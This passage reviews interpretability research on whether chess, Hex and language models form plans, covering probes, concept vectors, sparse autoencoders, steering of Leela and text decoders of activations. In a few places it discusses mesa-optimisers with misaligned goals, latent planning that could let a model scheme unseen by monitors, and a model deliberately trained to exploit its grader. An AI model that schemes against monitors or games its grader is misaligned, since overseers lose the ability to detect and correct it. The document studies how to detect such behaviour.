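A high score can also be misleading, because it may reflect something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. A probe for king safety, for example, might mainly be counting the pawns near the king. Researchers usually address this by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed, but chess concepts are hard to separate. If a queen under attack is pinned to its own king, moving it out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but this may put the network into a state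 that no real position produces, and its output may then mean little.

A low probe score can also be misleading. Stockfish's score for threats depends on how much weight it gives each one, so a probe might fail to predict that score even if AlphaZero represents every threat but weights them differently.

Each concept depends only on the current position, which is the main limitation for studying planning. Even a perfect probe for king safety couldn't show whether AlphaZero is planning to attack the king, defend it or leave it alone.

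### Recognising a pattern and playing it

A concept that a probe can read may have no effect on play. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues therefore used both probes and tests of behaviour to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board, and the first to connect them with an unbroken chain wins.

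Hex players learn useful patterns, the simplest of which is the bridge. Two pieces of the same colour form a bridge when two empty cells lie between them and each cell touches both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't separate the pieces. A bridge is something like a small abstract plan, because the player knows the pieces will connect but not which cell will connect them, which depends on the opponent.

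For each pattern, the researchers made 2,500 boards, some containing the pattern and others with its pieces scattered at random. They trained probes at every layer to tell the two kinds of board apart. As a control, they applied the same rearrangement of cells to every board, which kept all the information but destroyed the geometry that matters in Hex, and trained new probes on the results. The difference in accuracy between the original and control probes measured how well the network had encoded the pattern itself.

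In the behavioural tests, the opponent attacks the pattern in a position where the wrong reply loses the game. In the bridge test, for example, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent must fill the other to pass the test. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect, and the probes could detect them.

Probes detected short-term patterns best in the final layers. One such pattern is a bridge already linked to both of the player's sides, which wins the game at once when completed. Long-term patterns, such as a bridge standing alone in the middle of the board, are useful but far from decisive, and probes detected them best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term patterns bear more directly on the next move, or that recognising them requires information from the whole board and so takes more layers,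 but they didn't test either explanation.

They see a similar trend in McGrath and colleagues' chess results, though they call this their own informal reading. If the trend holds, the middle layers that Wichers and colleagues decoded would be a good place to look for long-term ideas. Those layers might represent patterns that matter later without encoding a later board position.

During training, the agent's behaviour started to improve before probe accuracy did. MCTS passed the behavioural tests first, and the policy head caught up as it learned to imitate the search. Play that looks strategic in AlphaZero's games may therefore come from the search, at a stage when the network has barely encoded the concept behind it.

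The agent also never fully learned the concept of a dead cell, which human players find useful. Neither player can affect the result by filling a dead cell, so playing there wastes a turn. At the end of training, the agent still played in dead cells in 25% of the relevant tests, and the probes detected them less accurately than other patterns. The researchers suggest that wasting a turn may not hurt the agent when it doesn't change who wins. Some human concepts may therefore matter little to the network.

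Passing a bridge test requires only one correct reply, so it doesn't show that the agent would build a bridge so that it could connect two groups later, which would be much better evidence of a plan. All the tests also involve stopping an opponent who is about to win, so a general habit of blocking might help with many of them. The researchers didn't check whether disrupting the representation of a bridge makes the agent fail, so the link between the probes and the behaviour is only a correlation.

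### Concepts drawn from better and worse lines

Probes for human concepts can't find ideas that people have no name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, avoided this limit by starting from the lines of play that AlphaZero compares using MCTS. From a given position, the search selects one line and rejects others. The researchers ran the network on the positions in these lines and looked for a direction in its hidden states that separates the selected line from the rejected ones.

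Let *x*ₜ⁺ be the position after *t* moves of the preferred line, *x*ₜ⁻ the position after *t* moves of a rejected line, and *z*(*x*) the network's hidden state for position *x* at some layer. A concept vector *v* should satisfy

*v* · *z*(*x*ₜ⁺) > *v* · *z*(*x*ₜ⁻) for every step *t*

Many directions may separate AlphaZero's preferred lines from the rejected ones. The researchers favour a direction, *v*, whose entries have a small total absolute value, which leaves most entries at zero and keeps the concept simple. If the preferred lines all kept a black knight out of play while the rejected lines released it, *v* might measure how restricted the knight is. The researchers call such concepts dynamic because they come from sequences of positions rather than single ones.

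This procedure produces many vectors, and some will reflect chance features of the lines the researchers used. They therefore kept only vectors that passed two tests.

The researchers first tested whether a concept can be taught. They collected positions where the vector's score was high, which they call prototypes. They took a version of AlphaZero from partway through training that usually chose different moves from the finished network in these positions. They trained this student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on prototypes it hadn't seen. If the student improved on the new positions, the vector had picked out positions with something useful in common.

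The other test is for novelty. The researchers ran the network on positions from AlphaZero's own games and from human games, and broke each collection of hidden states into its main directions of variation, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. They then measured how closely the first *k* directions can reproduce the concept vector:

error(*k*) = min ‖*v* − (*b*₁*u*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*u*ₖ)‖²

where the minimum is over all choices of the weights *b*. A vector counts as novel if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce it better than those from human games. This shows that the vector captures something more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play. It can't show that no person ever had the idea.

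Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of prototype positions without help, saw the lines that AlphaZero had calculated for those positions, and then solved new positions that represented the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the study, presents this as an example of extracting knowledge from a network without knowing beforehand what that knowledge is, then teaching it to people.

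The result suggests that at least some of the vectors represent real chess ideas, because strong players would have had little to learn from a random collection of positions. But the study included only four players. It also had no comparison group practising on other AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters learned from moves on a board, without a verbal description of the concept, so they may have learned something different from what the vector represents.

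These vectors are better candidates for strategic plans than probes for king safety are, because they come from comparing courses of action and the same vector can apply to many positions with different best moves. But the comparison takes place in MCTS. The search generated every position in the preferred and rejected lines, and the network then processed each one as input. The vector therefore shows how the network distinguishes positions along a good line from those along a bad one when it receives them, but not that the network represents where the good line leads when it receives only the first position.

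A network that only evaluates positions could pass the same test. If it represents a restricted knight as good for the opponent, its hidden states will differ between lines that restrict the knight and lines that don't, even if it never computes how to restrict it.

Teaching the student is somewhat better evidence, because the student learned to choose moves from the starting position alone. It shows that the finished network handles a group of positions consistently, in a way another network can learn. The researchers also tested the effect of amplifying concepts in the hidden state, which goes beyond correlation. Such a test would establish a plan only if amplifying the concept led to a coherent series of moves over several turns. A vector that changes only the next move could represent a preference for a type of move.

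### Splitting good lines from bad ones

Poupart (2024) extended this approach to Leela in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. He used one of Leela's convolutional networks, which is closer in design to AlphaZero's than the transformer in the look-ahead studies is. His method also starts with a good and a bad line from the same position, but it looks for many features at once instead of a single direction.

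A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, much like the substitutes that Lin and colleagues trained for Leela. Poupart gave his autoencoder the hidden state of the starting position together with that of a later position, first from the good line and then from the bad one. He divided the dictionary into common features *c* and differentiating features *d*, and added a loss

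*L* = ‖*c*⁺ − *c*⁻‖₁ + ‖*d*⁺ ⊙ *d*⁻‖₁

where the plus and minus signs mark the good and bad lines. The first term makes the common features agree, so that they describe what the two lines share. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so the second term penalises any differentiating feature that is active for both lines. In the ideal case, the *d* features would contain only what makes one line better than the other.

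Poupart checked this by training a probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a good line. Its F1 score was 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Guessing at random would score about 0.5 if good and bad lines were equally frequent, so the features meant to separate the lines barely did so. They also did hardly better than the features meant to ignore the difference. (Poupart's text says that the common features did better, but his table shows the reverse.)

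His other results are mostly qualitative. He selected some features by hand and looked at the boards where they were most active. One seems to concern protection. In one position it is active on the king, a safe square for the king, and the path between them. Another seems to mark threats by rooks, and in one position it points to a square from which a rook could give check.

A feature that marks a path to safety would be interesting because it would combine an aim with the steps needed to reach it. But Poupart chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, and he didn't test whether changing the features changes Leela's move. He also found that a feature can mean different things for White and Black, because the network's input flips the board when Black is to move. The study is more useful as a proposal for how to look for planning concepts than as evidence that Leela has them.

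### Correct moves that Leela abandons

Sandmann and colleagues have stronger evidence that strategic preferences affect a network's choice of move. Using the logit lens, they found that an inner layer of Leela often ranks the right move in a puzzle first, but the final output ranks another move higher. They call these forgotten puzzles.

The researchers used the same filters as the original look-ahead study but kept puzzles that Leela gets wrong after an earlier layer had the right move. They also required that Leela give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct moves before it had been played. This left 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the filters and that Leela solves.

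In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. Almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. When the researchers gave Leela's value head the positions after the correct move and after Leela's move, it rated the former higher in 97.0% of the puzzles.

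An inner layer might find the right move by luck, because the middle layers tend to favor checks and captures and the answer to a puzzle is often one of these. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square where the 3rd move lands still had an unusually large effect, and a probe found the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate in two, cutting the single attention connection between the target squares of the 3rd and 1st moves reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

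So luck doesn't explain all of these cases. The reversal also comes very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, and the last step that processes each square separately displaces it. In these puzzles, Leela seems to look ahead much as it normally does and then choose a different move.

### Measuring what each layer prefers

To find out what changes in the late layers, the researchers measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used the Stockfish 8 concepts again, but without training any probes. For a move *m* that leads from position *s* to position *s*′, the change in a concept *c* is

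Δ*c*ₘ = *c*(*s*′) − *c*(*s*)

They then averaged this change over all legal moves, weighting each move by the probability π_ℓ(*m*) that layer ℓ gives it:

Δ*c*_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(*m*) Δ*c*ₘ

The result, which the researchers call the layer's concept preference, is the expected change in the concept after a move drawn at random from the layer's probabilities. An invented position with three legal moves illustrates this. The concept is the safety of the player's own king, measured in hundredths of a pawn.

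| Move | Change in own king safety | Probability at a middle layer | Probability at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice a knight with check | −40 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Move a rook to an open file | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Move the king to a safer square | +30 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The middle layer's preference is 0.6 × (−40) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = −21. The last layer's preference is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = +7. Between these layers, the network has shifted towards moves that keep its king safe.

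Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's early and middle layers put more weight on making threats and exposing the opponent's king, while later layers put more on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The formula measures a layer's preference for king safety using Stockfish's definition of king safety and the actual position after each move. A layer can therefore show a strong preference for king safety without representing it at all. For example, it might favour castling because castling usually works. The measure also looks just one move ahead, so it would miss a move that weakens the king now to make it safer later.

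### Steering against safety

The researchers then tested whether the preference for safety causes Leela to abandon the right move. For positions from general play, they calculated which small change to the hidden state at a given layer would most increase the final output's preference for a concept. Averaging these changes gave a single direction *g*, which they added to the hidden state *h*:

*h*(new) = *h* + α · *H* · *g* / ‖*g*‖

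Here *H* is the average length of the hidden state at that layer, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. A negative α reduces the preference. This technique is called steering.

They chose the settings on a general collection of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The best setting made Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats (α = −0.5 at the second-to-last layer) and raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same settings, it recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

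Steering in random directions helped much less. Steering against the other safety concepts also worked, as did steering toward making threats and exposing the opponent's king. This is good causal evidence that something related to safe play affects Leela's choice of move and can outweigh a solution the network has partly computed.

Steering may do more than uncover hidden solutions. In the general collection, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that Leela had never solved at any layer, where there was no earlier correct choice to restore. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices or other forcing moves, so any push towards aggressive play should help somewhat, whether or not the network has already found the answer. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that steering both restores earlier answers and favours forcing moves in general. A useful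 control would be to push Leela directly towards checks and captures, without reference to safety, and count how many forgotten puzzles this recovers.

The push is also large, at half the average length of the hidden state. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the cause in only one. They don't know exactly how the last layer produces the preference for safety.

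That preference is probably sensible in ordinary games. On puzzles that Leela already solves, the full engine needs less search to find the right move when it uses the final layer's probabilities instead of the second-to-last layer's. On the forgotten puzzles, it needs more search with the final layer, but it still finds the solution if it searches enough. Since Leela's training target favours the correct moves in these puzzles, the researchers think Leela learned a heuristic that works on average and applies it to rare positions where it fails.

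### A preference is weaker than a plan

These results support part of what Wichers and colleagues proposed. Information that a chess player would describe in strategic terms influences Leela's choice of move during a forward pass, and a decoder for board positions couldn't read it. Leela also represents specific future moves, but the strategic information sometimes has more influence on its choice. A network can therefore represent a concrete line of play that it doesn't follow, so finding such a line isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

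But a preference for safety lacks much of what makes something a plan. The steering direction is the same in every position, whereas a plan to attack the kingside makes sense only in some. The preference also persists in puzzles where safe play throws away a win, so it doesn't reliably depend on whether safe play works in the position. It also has no steps, whereas a player who wants safety might decide to exchange queens and then bring the king behind a row of pawns, with each move preparing the next. Sandmann and colleagues measured only whether Leela's next move is safer.

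People would call such a preference a style in a human player. It affects which plans the player chooses, and it can make the player reject a winning sacrifice even after calculating it correctly. But a cautious player still has to work out what to do in each position, and the preference alone doesn't show whether Leela does that by forming an abstract plan, following a few concrete moves or recognising a familiar pattern.

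## What a failed decoding shows, and how to look for abstract plans

Wichers and colleagues wanted to read a chess network's plans because plans can reveal goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explains why a network's goals might be a concern. A mesa-optimiser is a network that has learned to run its own search for actions that meet an objective. Its objective has to agree with the training objective only in situations like those in training, and may differ elsewhere.

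Suppose a chess network has learned to aim for a safe king, which usually helps it win. In ordinary games, its results would look much the same as if it aimed to win. Researchers might see the difference in its plans if plan after plan ended with a safe king even when a win was available. A single plan would show much less, because the same plan can serve many goals. If nobody could read the plans, researchers would have to wait for games in which the two goals led to different moves. The plans could be unreadable even if the network concealed nothing, because training puts no pressure on it to use a readable format.

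Missing a plan matters more in a language model than in a game-playing network. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that hidden planning could let a model scheme without alerting the systems that monitor it. A decoder's failure to find a plan is reassuring only if the decoder would probably have found one that was there.

### How far a failure should lower belief in a plan

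Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after a failed decoding. In this invented example, someone starts with a probability of 0.3 that the network stores a plan as boards, 0.4 that it stores a plan in another format and 0.3 that it has no plan. The decoder produces consistent boards with probability 0.8 if the network stores its plan as boards, and by accident with probability 0.05 if it doesn't. To update on a failure, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of failure in that case, then divide by the sum of the products, which is 0.725.

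| | Belief before | Chance that the decoder finds no boards | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan stored as boards | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.08 |
| Plan in another format | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.52 |
| No plan | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.39 |

Belief in some kind of plan falls only from 0.70 to 0.61. A success would have told us far more, raising it to 0.95.

The failed chess decoding raises the probability of "another format" and of "no plan" by the same factor, about 1.31, because the decoder was equally likely to fail in both cases. Any reason to prefer one over the other must therefore come from other evidence, such as the patching experiments on Leela. "Another format" also covers future moves stored on squares, so only part of its 0.52 probability belongs to abstract plans.

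The next table shows how the result changes with the detector. The starting beliefs are the same, and each detector gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no plan.

| Detector | Chance of finding a plan stored as boards | Chance of finding a plan in another format | Belief in some plan after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak board decoder | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Board decoder from the example | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
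| Perfect board decoder | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Detector that reads several formats | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Perfecting the board decoder helps little, because most of the remaining probability is on plans that it can't read, so decoding more plan formats helps much more. The weak decoder may be the closest match to the real experiment, since Wichers and colleagues never tested their decoder on a chess network known to store future boards.

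### When "too abstract to decode" explains too much

The explanation that Wichers and colleagues prefer can be extended to explain any failure. If a board decoder finds nothing, the network may store moves instead. If probes for moves find nothing, it may store an aim, and if probes for familiar aims find nothing, the aim may be one that no chess player has named. Once the explanation allows for all of these, a failure is as likely with a plan as without one, so no failure could be evidence against a plan.

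The way out is to specify what the plan does, as with the kingside attack described earlier. Several observations would then count against an abstract plan:

- The hidden state adds nothing to a forecast of where White's pieces will go over the next ten turns, once the forecaster knows the current board and the network's move probabilities.
- Positions where the network pursues the same aim by different moves have no more in common in the hidden state than other positions with similar pawns and material.
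- Strengthening the supposed aim favours one type of move everywhere, even where the aim is hopeless.
- Erasing information about particular future moves ruins the network's long-term play, while erasing the supposed aim changes nothing.
- A method that reliably finds aims planted in other networks finds none in this one.

Something like this has already happened in Sokoban, where editing the agent's supposed choice of box or target hardly ever changed its behaviour. Tests can't rule out a plan in a form that nobody has imagined, but a plan that makes no difference to any test explains nothing about how the network plays.

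### Planned rhymes in language models

The best-studied plans outside games involve rhyme. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so it could improvise a rhyming line, choosing the rhyme only at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with planning, where the model chooses the rhyme first and fits the earlier words to it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found planning of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model had active features for "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different ending. By the definition used here, this plan is partly abstract, because it fixes the last word and leaves the words before it open.

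Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea into two conditions. The representation of a planned word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write earlier words that suit the planned word, which they call backward planning. Decoding the future word isn't enough to show planning. For example, a probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model could write this sequence without planning.

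In their simplest test, models continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, and the smallest always wrote "a". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the correct article less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. When writing rhyming couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

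In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that a probe alone can be misleading. Their probes could decode the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in large models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. Almost none switched in the other models, which had the information at the line break but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

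Results still vary with the method and the definition of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026), which uses steering rather than patching, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models.

### What each method must assume

Researchers looking for an abstract plan can choose between three broad methods, which differ in how much they have to guess beforehand.

| Method | What researchers must assume | What they can miss |
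|---|---|---|
| Probes for named concepts | Which aim to look for, how to label it, and that a simple probe can read it | Any aim that nobody thought to label |
| Unsupervised sparse features | That a hidden state is a sum of a few reusable features | Aims spread over many features, rare aims, and features nobody can interpret |
| Models that describe activations in words | That language can express the content, and that the model reports it rather than guessing | Aims without a name, and aims hidden among invented details |

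Finding sparse features doesn't require a list of aims, but someone still has to interpret them. In the Leela study by Lin and colleagues, three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two kinds of sparse feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary neurons.

The features the researchers list concern pieces, captures, checks, mating threats and lines of movement. One marks squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves. When this feature is active on a square, the description is correct 98.3% of the time, but the feature is active on only 39.5% of the squares that fit the description. None of the listed features represents a long-term aim. This is only weak evidence that the network has no such aims, because the list is a selection. The researchers also checked each feature with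 a rule that a program can apply to a single position, and a rule for "preparing a kingside attack" would have to cover later moves as well.

An audit of a language model suggests that sparse features may find the parts of a strategy without finding what connects them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Sparse features revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the common reason for them. A decoder that writes text revealed the reason near the middle of the network, but a decoder for a later layer found only the habits. A search for a kingside attack could likewise find the rook and pawn moves but miss their aim,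 or it could read the wrong layer.

### Decoders that write text

The decoder in that audit, a natural language autoencoder, has two parts. A verbaliser *V* receives a hidden state *h* and writes a description, and a reconstructor *R* tries to recover *h* from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

Both parts start as copies of the language model under study. They first learn from another model's summaries of what a language model might be thinking about at the end of a passage. After that, training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the hidden states. The decoders in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variation in those states.

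Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to Claude Opus 4.6 and the "grab it" couplet. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the model used this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They converted both versions back into hidden states and took the difference, Δ. They then changed the model's own hidden state to

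*h*(new) = *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is reasonable evidence that the description had picked up a plan the model was using, although the researchers point out that the change might simply make "mouse" more likely anywhere. A stronger intervention, replacing the hidden state outright, had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

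These descriptions also contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four decoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The descriptions still carry real information, since a second language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained three such decoders, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed roughly constant.

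Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a description is true. An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, tests this by training a decoder for a small Qwen model on deliberately false summaries. Although 99.3% of this decoder's claims were implausible, it ended up explaining 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a decoder that started from ordinary summaries. The reconstructor may rely mostly on the final words of the passage, which even the false descriptions tend to quote correctly, or it may learn to decode the falsehoods.

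Lek and colleagues also found a blind spot in the training objective. Hidden states and reconstructions all have length 1, and if μ is the average of the hidden states that fit a description, the lowest possible expected loss is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose four directions are equally likely: up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the loss is 2. A description that correctly rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the loss is still 2 and the decoder gets no reward for the description.

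Finding a plan requires telling a true description from a similar false one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this ability using the reconstructor. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched descriptions to the right hidden state over states from different conversations. But it ranked the original description above a version with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. A decoder with the same weakness might show that a chess position involves an attack, but not reliably on which side of the board. The false claims were about the contents of conversations, so the test did not measure how well such decoders describe plans.

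According to the Alignment Forum post, 64% of the Opus 4.6 decoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. This is mildly encouraging for decoding abstract plans, which are more like themes, but these claims too were about the input text.

Other decoders, called activation oracles, answer questions about a hidden state. This makes it easy to ask about a particular aim, but the question itself can suggest an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that even improved versions often give made-up answers, though less often when they receive more activations, and that repeating a question gives some idea of how uncertain the answer is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence an oracle states is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026)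 describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle may report no plan even when the network has one.

A text decoder for a chess network would need a separate language model, as QUEEN has, and that model could guess a sensible plan from the position of the pieces. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a similar problem in language models, where descriptions for some tasks contained only information that a reader could get from the input text. In a small example from *Activation Oracles* (2025), asking a model follow-up questions exposed its factual errors about a film roughly as well as an oracle did. A chess decoder would therefore need to be compared with a reader that sees only the board, the control suggested for QUEEN.

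### A sound test for chess

A test of abstract planning could begin with control networks that contain a known plan, which the chess decoding experiment lacked. Researchers could plant an abstract plan by forcing a network's middle layers to pass on one of a few codes, for "attack on the kingside", "advance on the queenside" or "exchange into an endgame", and then training the later layers to choose moves that serve the coded aim. Other networks would store future boards or future moves, and one would have no planted plan and too little capacity to look ahead. A team that didn't know which network was which would apply the same detectors to all of them. The results would replace the invented rates of 0.8 and 0.05 with measured ones, though these would probably be optimistic, since a planted aim is likely to be tidier than one that a network develops for itself.

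Next, the researchers need quiet positions with several moves of nearly equal value. To label the aims, they could let the network play each position many times, with a little randomness, and record where its pieces go. The network has to play these games without MCTS, which could supply the plan itself. The set should include positions with the same aim but different best moves, and positions with the same best move but different aims. For example, a rook move to e3 may prepare to bring the rook to h3, near the enemy king, or to place a second rook behind it on the e-file. A probe that only detects the coming move couldn't distinguish these two aims.

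The researchers would train a probe for the kingside attack on positions where the network prefers a pawn advance, then test it where the network prefers a rook or knight move. The probe should beat the same probe trained on the raw input, on the network's move probabilities, and on a weaker network that doesn't pursue such attacks. The researchers should fix the aims, layers and passing scores beforehand, so that they can't respond to a failure by searching for some other aim.

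Even a successful probe could read information that the network doesn't use, as happened with the rhymes. So the researchers would strengthen the aim in the hidden state and look at later moves as well as the next one. Within a single forward pass, probes for future moves should shift towards various moves that serve the attack. If the researchers repeat the push every turn, the network should play a sensible sequence of moves, such as closing the centre before advancing the pawns in front of its own king. As a control, they would apply an equally strong push towards any move near the enemy king. If that produced the same play, the original direction would represent a general preference for aggressive moves rather than a plan.

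They should also add a defender to some positions so that the attack no longer works, which should weaken both the aim and the effect of the push.

If the detectors found the planted aims but found nothing in the ordinary network, we should be much less confident that it forms abstract plans of that kind. But the result would apply only to the aims that people had thought to label. Sparse features and text decoders could suggest others, which would have to pass the same probe and intervention tests.
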